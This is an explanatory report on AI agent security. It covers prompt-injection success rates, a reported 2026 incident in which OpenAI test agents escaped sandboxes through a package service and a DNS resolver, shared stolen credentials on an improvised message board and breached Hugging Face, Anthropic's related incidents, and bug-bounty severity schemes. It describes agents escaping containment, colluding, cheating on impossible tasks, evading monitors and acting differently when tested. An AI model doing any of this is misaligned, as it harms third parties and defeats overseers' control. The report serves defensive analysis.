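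TechFeed describes a benchmark that Anthropic developed with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes. It contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from the July system card, the safety report that Anthropic publishes with a model. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rates were 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan later launched a public tracker, where attack success rates within 15 attempts range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

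A single rate per model hides large differences between uses. VentureBeat reports from the February card that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. The attacker also matters. Opus 4.8 failed on 0.5% of single attempts in the benchmark, but VentureBeat reports a rate of 7.03% for the same model in a coding test with an adaptive attacker, or 2.09% with safeguards.

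The earlier example of a gatekeeper that fails 1% of the time assumed independent attempts. Under that assumption, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The next table compares this formula with measured results, including older figures for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

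| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |

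The formula overestimates the success rate over repeated attempts, probably because the single-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard scenarios. Once attempts have succeeded in the easy scenarios, only the hard ones remain. Even so, the success rate rose from below 5% for a single attempt to 63% over a hundred attempts.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. If 5,000 agents read the same text planted in a popular software package, a 0.2% success rate means about ten hijacked agents, even though each owner faced only one attempt.

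Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode on 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 or two other recent Claude models. The test gives little evidence of auto mode's own effect, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded in an average of only 0.09% of attempts even without any safeguards. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7. A checker had more scope to reduce successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI's own automatic reviewer lowered the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

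Results near zero can also mean that a test has become too easy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so it trained a stronger automated attacker. Human attackers still succeeded at least once against each of 13 leading models in a competition described by Dziemian (2026) in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, where 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks.

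### An order of repair

For a coding agent that runs on a developer's machine, this evidence favours protecting the controls' settings first. The Copilot flaw allowed one file edit to make the approval prompts worthless, and a better model or checker adds little if the agent can turn it off. The repair is fairly small, since ordinary code can refuse writes to a list of files. That list should include settings that decide what happens when a control is missing. Claude Almanac notes that Claude Code treats an unavailable sandbox as a hard failure only if administrators set an option.

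Limits on the agent's file and network access come next. They apply whether the agent is following an attacker's instructions or has misunderstood its user, and they cap the damage from actions that the checker wrongly allows. They also reduce the number of approval prompts, so developers are more likely to read the ones that remain.

Improving the model-based checks comes third because the gains are partial and harder to verify. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the checker caught about half of those it had missed before the work with Apollo, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. The checks are still necessary because much of the possible damage can happen inside any useful sandbox.

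One reason to rank automatic action checks higher is that they can stop harmful actions that network restrictions would allow. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It also stopped Claude from taking full administrative control of a cloud account when the task needed only read access to billing. A list of approved domains would not have prevented either action, because an agent that works on the cluster or cloud account needs a network connection to it. A team whose agents hold production credentials should narrow those credentials early, and until then the checker may be its most valuable layer.

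Sandboxes also limit what an agent can do. Anthropic calls them "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network or host access breaks the isolation. Developers who tire of this may bypass every control. If a team already runs many sessions without checks, it makes sense to turn on auto mode now and build the sandbox afterwards. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for such users, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

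Protecting settings has a similar but smaller drawback. Developers sometimes want an agent to edit build files, and prompting for every edit would bring back some of the approval fatigue. The list of protected files will also be incomplete whenever somebody installs a new tool.

Sandboxes also have flaws, as isolation failures in AI laboratories' own research systems showed in 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and set more than 1,800 tasks, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These are not escape rates for normal use, but they suggest that training can greatly reduce how often a model exploits a flaw, which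 is a reason to move to a newer model early if the upgrade is easy. However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A repair to the sandbox is easier to verify, because a tester can repeat the escape and see whether the code now blocks it.

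## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's repair plan

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and went looking for the answers without anyone having planted instructions to do so. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with dates for the main failures, alerts and repairs.

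### The way out through a package service

OpenAI ran each agent's code in a container and set the container's network limits separately. Depending on the task, an agent might have no internet access or only a controlled web cache. Agents still had to install software, so OpenAI hosted JFrog's package service, Artifactory, inside the research environment. Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet and served them to the containers.

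On 9 July an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then exploited flaws in Artifactory to make the service send requests on its behalf. Artifactory needed internet access to function, so its requests got out, much as the approved Teams service let data out in EchoLeak.

Agents had tried this two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent in a training run attacked Artifactory to get online files that its task depended on but that it could not open. That attempt failed, but other agents had succeeded by 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

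OpenAI also meant most agents to work in isolation from one another, but many workloads shared one Artifactory and one credential for it, and agents could write files there. On 12 May an agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Others found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board without needing any vulnerability to do so. By July agents were using it to share stolen credentials and working attack methods, so each could start from what the others had found.

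### Credentials that opened further systems

The shared credential was supposed to give agents access to packages. On 26 June agents exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials to gain administrator rights. OpenAI discovered this on 5 July, after heavy agent traffic crashed the service. It rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable paths.

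On 13 July agents used a different flaw to steal the key that Artifactory uses to sign access tokens. Anyone who holds that key can issue new administrator tokens, so deleting the accounts an intruder has created does not lock them out. On 19 July agents running on another internal model found the key material in a readable part of the cache and became administrators again. The same day, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials, including some used by the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An intruder with the sensors' secrets might also be able to interfere with alerts, in which case access control and monitoring would fail together.

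Credentials mattered just as much on Hugging Face's side. In a public dataset, an agent found 14 valid user tokens with write access. Agents used these tokens and previously unknown flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. The servers held credentials for other systems, and in under 13 hours the agents went from one server process to administrative access across several clusters.

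*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, in which the agents first reached a launchpad through other parties' infrastructure. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze) reports that the activity ended after Hugging Face's security team cut network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

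### Alerts and the decisions that followed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
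| 5 July | Responders found the administrator-level compromise after the outage | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and rebuilt the message board | None until 19 July |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory identities | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

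The decision of 27 June appears to have been the most damaging. The alert was correct, and the responders had identified the message board and the use of Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. They may have thought this activity was normal for a hacking evaluation. A better detector would not have changed that decision, but a rule that a run must stop once an agent leaves its assigned environment probably would have.

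The final alert came three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. It concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's systems, an attack OpenAI describes as separate from the events at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the breach only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory.

### Why a patch to Artifactory would not have been enough

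After the rebuild of 5 and 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through Artifactory failed, so a tester who repeated only those attempts would have concluded that the repair worked. But agents were back on the internet less than two days after the new instance came online. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes later listed eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. A team that patched each flaw as it became known would have stayed behind the agents, which were finding the flaws first.

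Fixing every flaw in Artifactory would still have left agents other routes. In May, they also got out through the web cache, where they used exposed Hugging Face tokens to set up a relay. The message board did not depend on a software flaw, and the stolen signing key would have stayed valid after a patch until someone replaced it. On 19 July, agents escaped from a container by exploiting a published Linux flaw. Ordinary patching deadlines cover published flaws but cannot cover those the defender does not know about.

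The evaluation itself gave agents a reason to look for ways out. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the board more often. OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks or capped the effort spent on them, though a vulnerability scanner would not have identified these repairs. Either one would have taken far less work than rebuilding a network, but OpenAI would then have learned less about the limits of its models.

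### Safeguards that ran only in production

OpenAI claims that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe, and that its filters for dangerous cyber work would have flagged the agents' output. In a new test with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its baseline. OpenAI also claims that Codex's automatic reviewer, the same kind of control as Claude Code's checker, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined.

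The filter result is weak evidence because ExploitGym tasks require working exploits, so a filter would also flag an agent that only followed its instructions. The Codex result is more useful, but OpenAI calls it preliminary. A hundredfold reduction might still leave a few attempts among many long runs, and one success is enough once agents can share it.

OpenAI also claims that its current chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used hindsight to improve its monitor for the review of this incident, so a test on the same incident may overstate how well the monitor works. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on 27 June.

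When Anthropic tested such monitors on its own incidents, described below, they missed the most serious one because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught these behaviours reliably.

If OpenAI's claim is right, the company already had much of the protection it needed but had not applied it where its strongest models worked with the fewest restrictions. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left deployment safeguards off because the test was meant to measure cyber capabilities. That is a good reason to switch off filters that refuse cyber work, but a much weaker one for omitting monitoring of the agents' reasoning or a reviewer for actions outside the test, since both can operate without stopping an agent from attacking its assigned target.

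### What OpenAI changed, required and promised

OpenAI first contained the agents. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym altogether, deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages. It also paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way to run code and then decided which workloads could resume, case by case.

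OpenAI separately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. This stage of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned such run was still on hold, pending smaller runs and more evidence of alignment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the new measures as more than a reaction to the breach. It had also found signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities.

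The technical report lists many measures under the heading "Changes made", but describes several as still in development. The table groups the measures by their status as of late August.

| Part of the plan | Done in July | Required of work that resumed | Unfinished in late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and access | Denied outbound traffic at first and removed Artifactory from the container service | No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work, except through a cache where needed | Tighter lists of destinations across all research clusters |
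| Confined execution | Moved container workloads into small virtual machines | Virtual machines for high-risk code, with separate network limits at sandbox and cluster level | Isolation or replacement of the remaining shared services |
| Security testing | Began rebuilding compromised systems | Review of each workload | Continuous attacks by OpenAI's own models on its defences |
| Alerting | Investigated and removed known footholds | Monitoring suited to the workload | Common monitoring across research, more sensors, tripwires and a tool to halt evaluations by type |
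| Chain-of-thought monitoring | None reported | Monitoring of all tool-using training and evaluation for models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level | Coverage of every workload with tools |
| Alignment | Shut down the research model's family and locked its weights | More evidence of alignment before the largest run | Wider training against cheating and unauthorised actions |
| Incident response | Stopped the evaluation and notified Hugging Face | A 30-minute limit on unresolved severe alerts | Severity triggers, clearer authority to stop work and automatic shutdown |

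The network and execution measures address the way defences failed in July. OpenAI wants separate network limits on high-risk code at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, so that an agent that controls the sandbox still cannot connect outward. It also wants to prevent compromised services from changing their own limits, and to make any service reachable from a sandbox at least as hard to escape through as the sandbox itself.

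Automated testing is meant to find new gaps that open as people add exceptions and connect services. A boundary that passed a test in August may have a gap in October. OpenAI plans to have models attack the boundaries repeatedly, and to add traps and automatic probes that check whether alerts still fire.

Among the measures with published computing requirements, chain-of-thought monitoring needed the most, at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the work it monitors. Small detectors run on every token, and more powerful systems investigate what they flag. Monitoring is required whenever Astra is used with tools, including outside training and evaluation. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of surfacing a concern. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects the staff who are paged to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.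 This reverses the burden of proof that had let the June run continue.

The alignment work addresses why agents leave the task. OpenAI is expanding the rewards for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping safely, and it is building training situations that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It also plans thresholds for deciding whether misbehaviour during training needs immediate containment or whether a correction can wait until the next run. These measures may remove behaviour that no network rule addresses, but they take longest to verify because models that behave well in training may not do so in a new environment.

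For incident response, OpenAI promised to define which behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. These rules deserved high priority because they cost little compared with new infrastructure and directly address the failures of late May and 27 June.

### An order without a ranking method

OpenAI's technical report contains no method for ranking repairs. It classes workloads as higher or lower risk and sorts alerts by severity, but it gives no likelihoods, scores or estimates of how much each repair reduces risk. It warns that agents can chain flaws, stolen credentials and excess permissions into attack paths that a team would miss if it judged each weakness alone. Ranking the Artifactory CVEs by CVSS score would have missed such paths, because CVSS scores each vulnerability separately.

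Stopping all agents from running code partly replaces ranking vulnerabilities, because it contains every weakness that only agents can reach, whatever its score. The team then has to rank the work it wants to restart. OpenAI chose to move safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first. This is understandable, since that research should help make later runs safer. But a safety evaluation caused this breach, so a workload's purpose is a poor guide to how dangerous it is to run.

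Few companies could stop so much at once, and OpenAI acknowledged from the start that its controls came "at the cost of research velocity". A shop with one support agent could do the same on a small scale by disconnecting the agent from the customer table until the shop had narrowed the agent's credentials.

OpenAI had ranked its workloads by risk before the breach. It said in its August account that it concentrated chain-of-thought monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the highest-risk workloads because they combined capable models with tools and sensitive systems. By those criteria, evaluations such as ExploitGym belonged at the top of the ranking, because they combined a capable model with tools, fewer safeguards and an instruction to attack something.

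### The DNS incident of 20 September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent again got past its internet restrictions. It was training on a search task and was supposed to have only an offline copy of the web. The web proxy blocked its direct attempt to contact a public chatbot, but the environment's DNS resolver, which looks up the network addresses of domain names, could still reach the public internet. The agent used the resolver to pass questions to a chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent sent 18 more questions after a successful test. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked for ways to get wider access to the web.

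The DNS resolver in this incident, like Artifactory in July, was a supporting service that the sandbox needed and that had its own connection to the outside. In its August plan, OpenAI had identified this class of weakness and promised to limit alternative paths through shared services, but the repair had not covered this resolver. To fix a whole class of weakness, a team needs an inventory of everything in it, and old services that nobody thinks of as internet connections are the easiest to leave out.

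Detection was much faster than in July, when eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to act. Monitoring flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI treated this as one of its most severe alerts, the delay was five times the half-hour it had set in August.

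Training had not prevented the behaviour either. OpenAI reported that its reward signal already penalised such actions correctly, but still decided not to resume training the model.

The immediate harm was small, so a severity score based on damage would probably have been low. OpenAI still paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. That response makes sense because other runs relied on the same restrictions, just as teams had relied on Copilot's approval prompts to contain other weaknesses.

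OpenAI would end the second pause only after confirming that the gap was closed and carrying out further attacks on the system. The confirmation covers that specific gap, while further attacks might find others of the same kind. OpenAI also added blocking controls at two independent layers and, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026), restricted DNS queries.

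On 28 September OpenAI proposed preparing safety cases before training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. OpenAI already had one for the September run, and Business Standard quotes its two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false and the second was true, but a safety case also has to show that someone or something will stop the run after the alert.

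A safety case can help a team rank repairs because it states the assumptions that have to be true. The team can first test the assumptions that the most runs depend on, and treat any that fails as urgent even if nobody has been harmed. The method works only as far as the safety case includes the right assumptions, and a written argument could make a team more confident than its tests justify.

### Anthropic's response to its own incidents

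Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during cyber evaluations. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the outside partner that built the test environments had mistakenly left them connected, so the models did not have to break out of anything. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

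Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for what it describes as a brief period, internal ones. It also stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reports that it was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause. By 31 August, external evaluations and most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk training environments still needed a manual review or an improved classifier.

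Before the evaluations resumed, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. External partners had to agree to check the network configuration before every evaluation, state what was in scope, monitor runs live and confirm each challenge had a solution. Checking the configuration should come first, because it takes little effort and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all of its incidents. It would not have found the unknown Artifactory flaws in OpenAI's incident, so Anthropic also asks partners to have the model attack the sandbox under close supervision before an evaluation starts.

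Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says this was part of a company-wide effort that began in early April, before the July disclosures, though ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents it as a new step. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

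That effort reduced standing access to model weights and customer data, blocked outbound traffic from computing clusters by default and retired shared internal services. Several of these measures resemble repairs that OpenAI made after its breach. But the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had put its strongest protection around other work and left deliberately unguarded models in environments it checked less closely.

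Anthropic also had trouble acting on warnings. During a month-long freeze in April, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults such as impossible tasks or rewards a model could get by cheating. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

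The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that an incident from April had gone unnoticed for about three months and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The first review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

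## Microsoft's severity ratings for AI vulnerabilities

Microsoft's Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems is a published method for ranking the reports it receives from outside researchers. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles reports of flaws in the company's products, uses it to rate findings about AI systems as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. The rating also affects how much a researcher earns from Microsoft's bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. OpenAI published no method for ranking its repairs after the Hugging Face breach.

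An earlier Microsoft guide by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) listed threats to machine learning but gave them no severity levels. The current classification assigns them mostly by what the attacker achieves.

### What moves a report up or down

Microsoft sorts AI vulnerabilities into three categories. Inference manipulation changes a model's answer to a single request without changing the model. It covers prompt injection and input perturbation, in which an attacker alters a valid input, such as an image, to make the model give a wrong answer. Model manipulation means tampering with a model during training, for example by adding poisoned records that create a hidden behaviour. Inferential information disclosure means working out confidential information from a model's answers, such as whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

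| Finding | Highest rating | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection or perturbation that takes another user's data or performs privileged actions as that user | Critical | Important if the victim has to click |
| Injection or perturbation that only influences the output | No level (content-related issue) | Does not apply |
| Poisoned model or training data | Critical | Low if only the attacker is affected |
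| Copying a model through its answers | Critical | Important or Low if the model is less confidential |
| Reconstructing training records or inferring private attributes | Important | Moderate or Low for less sensitive data |
| Extracting another user's input | Important | Low for general or public data |
| Inferring whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low for general or public data |
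| Extracting the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions | Not in scope | Does not apply |

MSRC also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but the classification gives no fixed deduction for difficulty.

The sensitivity of the data affects the rating only in the third category. As the table is worded, an injection that leaks data without a click is Critical whether it exposes a lunch menu or the payroll. Extracting another user's confidential input through the model's answers is only Important, although this also exposes private data.

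Microsoft lowers an AI injection vulnerability from Critical to Important if the attack requires even one click from the user. For Windows, however, it treats opening a link or previewing an email as normal use, and lowers some ratings only for "extensive" interaction, such as typing in a web address or clicking through a decision dialog. The Windows standard seems more realistic for assistants too, since people routinely click links in the answers they get.

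The Windows ratings are more lenient towards flaws that trigger a warning. If a flaw triggers a prompt before it compromises a user's computer, its rating can drop from Critical to Important, regardless of how likely users are to click through the prompt. The paid testers of Claude Code rarely rejected dangerous commands, so a prompt alone is a weak reason to lower a rating.

### Two reports and a case between them

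In the first report, a user persuades Copilot to write that Microsoft has gone bankrupt and sends MSRC a screenshot. Nobody else sees the answer, and the user gains no data or new powers. The report therefore counts as a content-related issue and gets no severity level. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced the classification, explains that a manipulated response shown only to the attacker is not an in-scope vulnerability, although researchers may still report it to the product team. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version, pays nothing for such a report but provides an "AI derived harm" option for submitting it.

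In the second report, a stranger emails someone who uses an AI assistant. Text planted in the email makes the assistant copy a private message into a web request to the stranger's server. The flaw is Critical because the victim's data leaves without the victim doing anything, but it would be Important if the victim had to click a link first. Ordinary use of the assistant probably does not count as interaction here. Microsoft's CVSS assessment of EchoLeak recorded no user interaction, even though the employee had to ask Copilot a question.

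Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for a Critical inference manipulation vulnerability in the consumer Copilot, and up to $12,000 for a Critical information disclosure vulnerability. A report that qualifies as both earns the higher amount. Microsoft halves both maximums if the victim has to click.

The method works less well when planted text misleads someone other than the attacker. Suppose an employee asks an assistant for a supplier's bank details, and a forged invoice in a shared folder makes it answer with the attacker's account number. Under the current wording, this is a content-related issue because the attacker has only influenced the output, and the assistant has not leaked anything or acted on the employee's behalf. The classification stays the same even if the employee then pays a large bill into the wrong account.

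Microsoft's original explanation would have supported a higher rating. Under it, severity was higher if other users directly saw the manipulated response, or if somebody used the response to make decisions that affected those users. The current classification keeps a similar test for poisoned models, so a model trained to give the same false account number could be Critical. Poisoning may deserve more concern because it can affect everyone who uses the model, but one forged invoice in a shared folder can also mislead everyone who asks about that supplier. MSRC reserves the right to classify cases that the table does not cover, so a researcher who reported the forged invoice would depend on its discretion.

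### Flaws that combine with designed behaviour

Microsoft's ratings for Windows take into account whether a vulnerability can combine with "By-Design behavior", meaning something Windows does on purpose, to reach a higher class of vulnerability. If it can, Microsoft rates it at the higher class. Microsoft's example is an elevation of privilege flaw, which gives an attacker extra privileges, that can lead to remote code execution, where the attacker runs programs on the machine from elsewhere.

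For instance, a flaw might only let an attacker put a file into a folder, but Windows by design runs every program in that folder at the next login. The attacker ends up running code, so the flaw is classed as code execution. This makes sense because Microsoft will not patch a feature that works as intended, so attackers can keep using it to run the files they plant.

The rule does not cover two flaws that become serious only together. The Windows ratings give Low severity to a fake dialog that is one part of a larger attack. Their example is an attack in which the user must then fall victim to a separate browser bug. A team that repairs only highly rated flaws could leave both flaws in such an attack unrepaired.

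The AI classification has no equivalent rule about combinations, but for prompt injection it partly achieves the same result because severity depends on the "resulting security impact". An assistant is designed to read email and open web pages. These features turn a planted sentence into a data leak, and MSRC rates the severity of the leak. Microsoft scored the flaw in GitHub Copilot's coding agent on the same basis.

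This works only if the researcher demonstrates the whole chain. Suppose one person reports that Copilot follows instructions planted in email, and another reports that its page can load images through a relay on an approved domain. The first report shows only manipulated output, and the second shows a way to send data out but no stolen data. The AI ratings include no instruction for MSRC to combine the two reports. The Copilot bounty does recognise one kind of chain. It normally excludes flaws that redirect a user to another web address, but accepts them if they combine with another vulnerability to produce a more severe one.

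### Bounties at Google and OpenAI

A bug bounty's scope and payouts influence where outside researchers spend their time, and therefore which flaws a vendor learns about. Google moved AI findings into a separate reward programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information, copy a model's parameters or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. It excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own content rules) and alignment issues.

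Google apparently excludes injection only as a finding in itself and pays for what it leads to, much as Microsoft does. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two injections among Google's examples of qualifying bugs. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

Google's rewards also depend on the product. An attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 in a standard one. Leaking sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either, and up to $10,000 in the remaining products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that multipliers can raise the total to $30,000. In its flagship products, Google therefore pays more for harmful changes than for leaks, whereas Microsoft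 rates both equally severe.

OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty in March for problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The bounty covers planted text that hijacks a victim's agent, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. ShadowLeak would have met that threshold, since it succeeded every time in Radware's final tests. An attack that works one time in ten would fall short, although it could still do great damage if used against many victims.

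The threshold is also hard to check with a few attempts, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many runs to use. If each test consists of ten independent runs, an attack with a true success rate of 60% would succeed fewer than five times in about 17% of tests, and one with a true rate of 40% would succeed at least five times in about 37% of tests.

The same finding can go to different teams at the three companies.

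| Finding | Microsoft (consumer Copilot) | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes an assistant leak a victim's data | Security bounty | AI reward programme | Safety bounty, if it works at least half the time |
| A user reaches features beyond their permissions | Security bounty | AI reward programme | Security bounty |
| A jailbreak produces forbidden content | Unpaid content report | Unpaid report inside the product | Excluded, except in private campaigns on certain harms |

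OpenAI's two teams may pass reports to each other. Which team handles a report matters to researchers because the rewards differ. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the maximum for a safety report at $7,500, while Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports rewards of nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws.

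Awards in Microsoft's bounty programme do not follow severity either. A Critical inference manipulation earns at most $8,000, but an Important code injection earns up to $20,000. Code injection may take more skill to find, so the difference need not reflect Microsoft's view of the danger. Still, it gives researchers who depend on bounty income a good reason to look for something other than prompt injection. Microsoft has also offered a temporary bonus during a live hacking event to encourage researchers to look for prompt injection.

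### Why vendors exclude findings, and what researchers object to

According to SecurityWeek, Google does not think a reward programme is "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It prefers reports made inside the product, which should include the model used and the context. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covers its products generally, distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from the potential for abuse, which often comes with a useful feature that Google may want to protect rather than switch off. OpenAI will consider some findings outside its listed categories if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps", though a single bad answer often can't be fixed that way.

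Other exclusions depend on whether a report adds anything new. Google (2023) ruled out harmful uses of AI that other tools already make possible, and issues it already knew about. Microsoft's Copilot bounty normally excludes whole categories for which the company is "actively investigating broad mitigations". This can save MSRC from paying for many wordings of the same injection while engineers work on a fix for the whole category. But until that fix is in place, researchers have less reason to report new routes that attackers could use.

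Vendors also limit scope because they cannot read every report. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that reports are three times as long on average. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes Google's explanation that automated submissions were increasing and most were invalid. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, also attributes the decision to overwhelmed reviewers. The pause gives reviewers time for better reports about other products, but it also discourages valid reports about the excluded ones.

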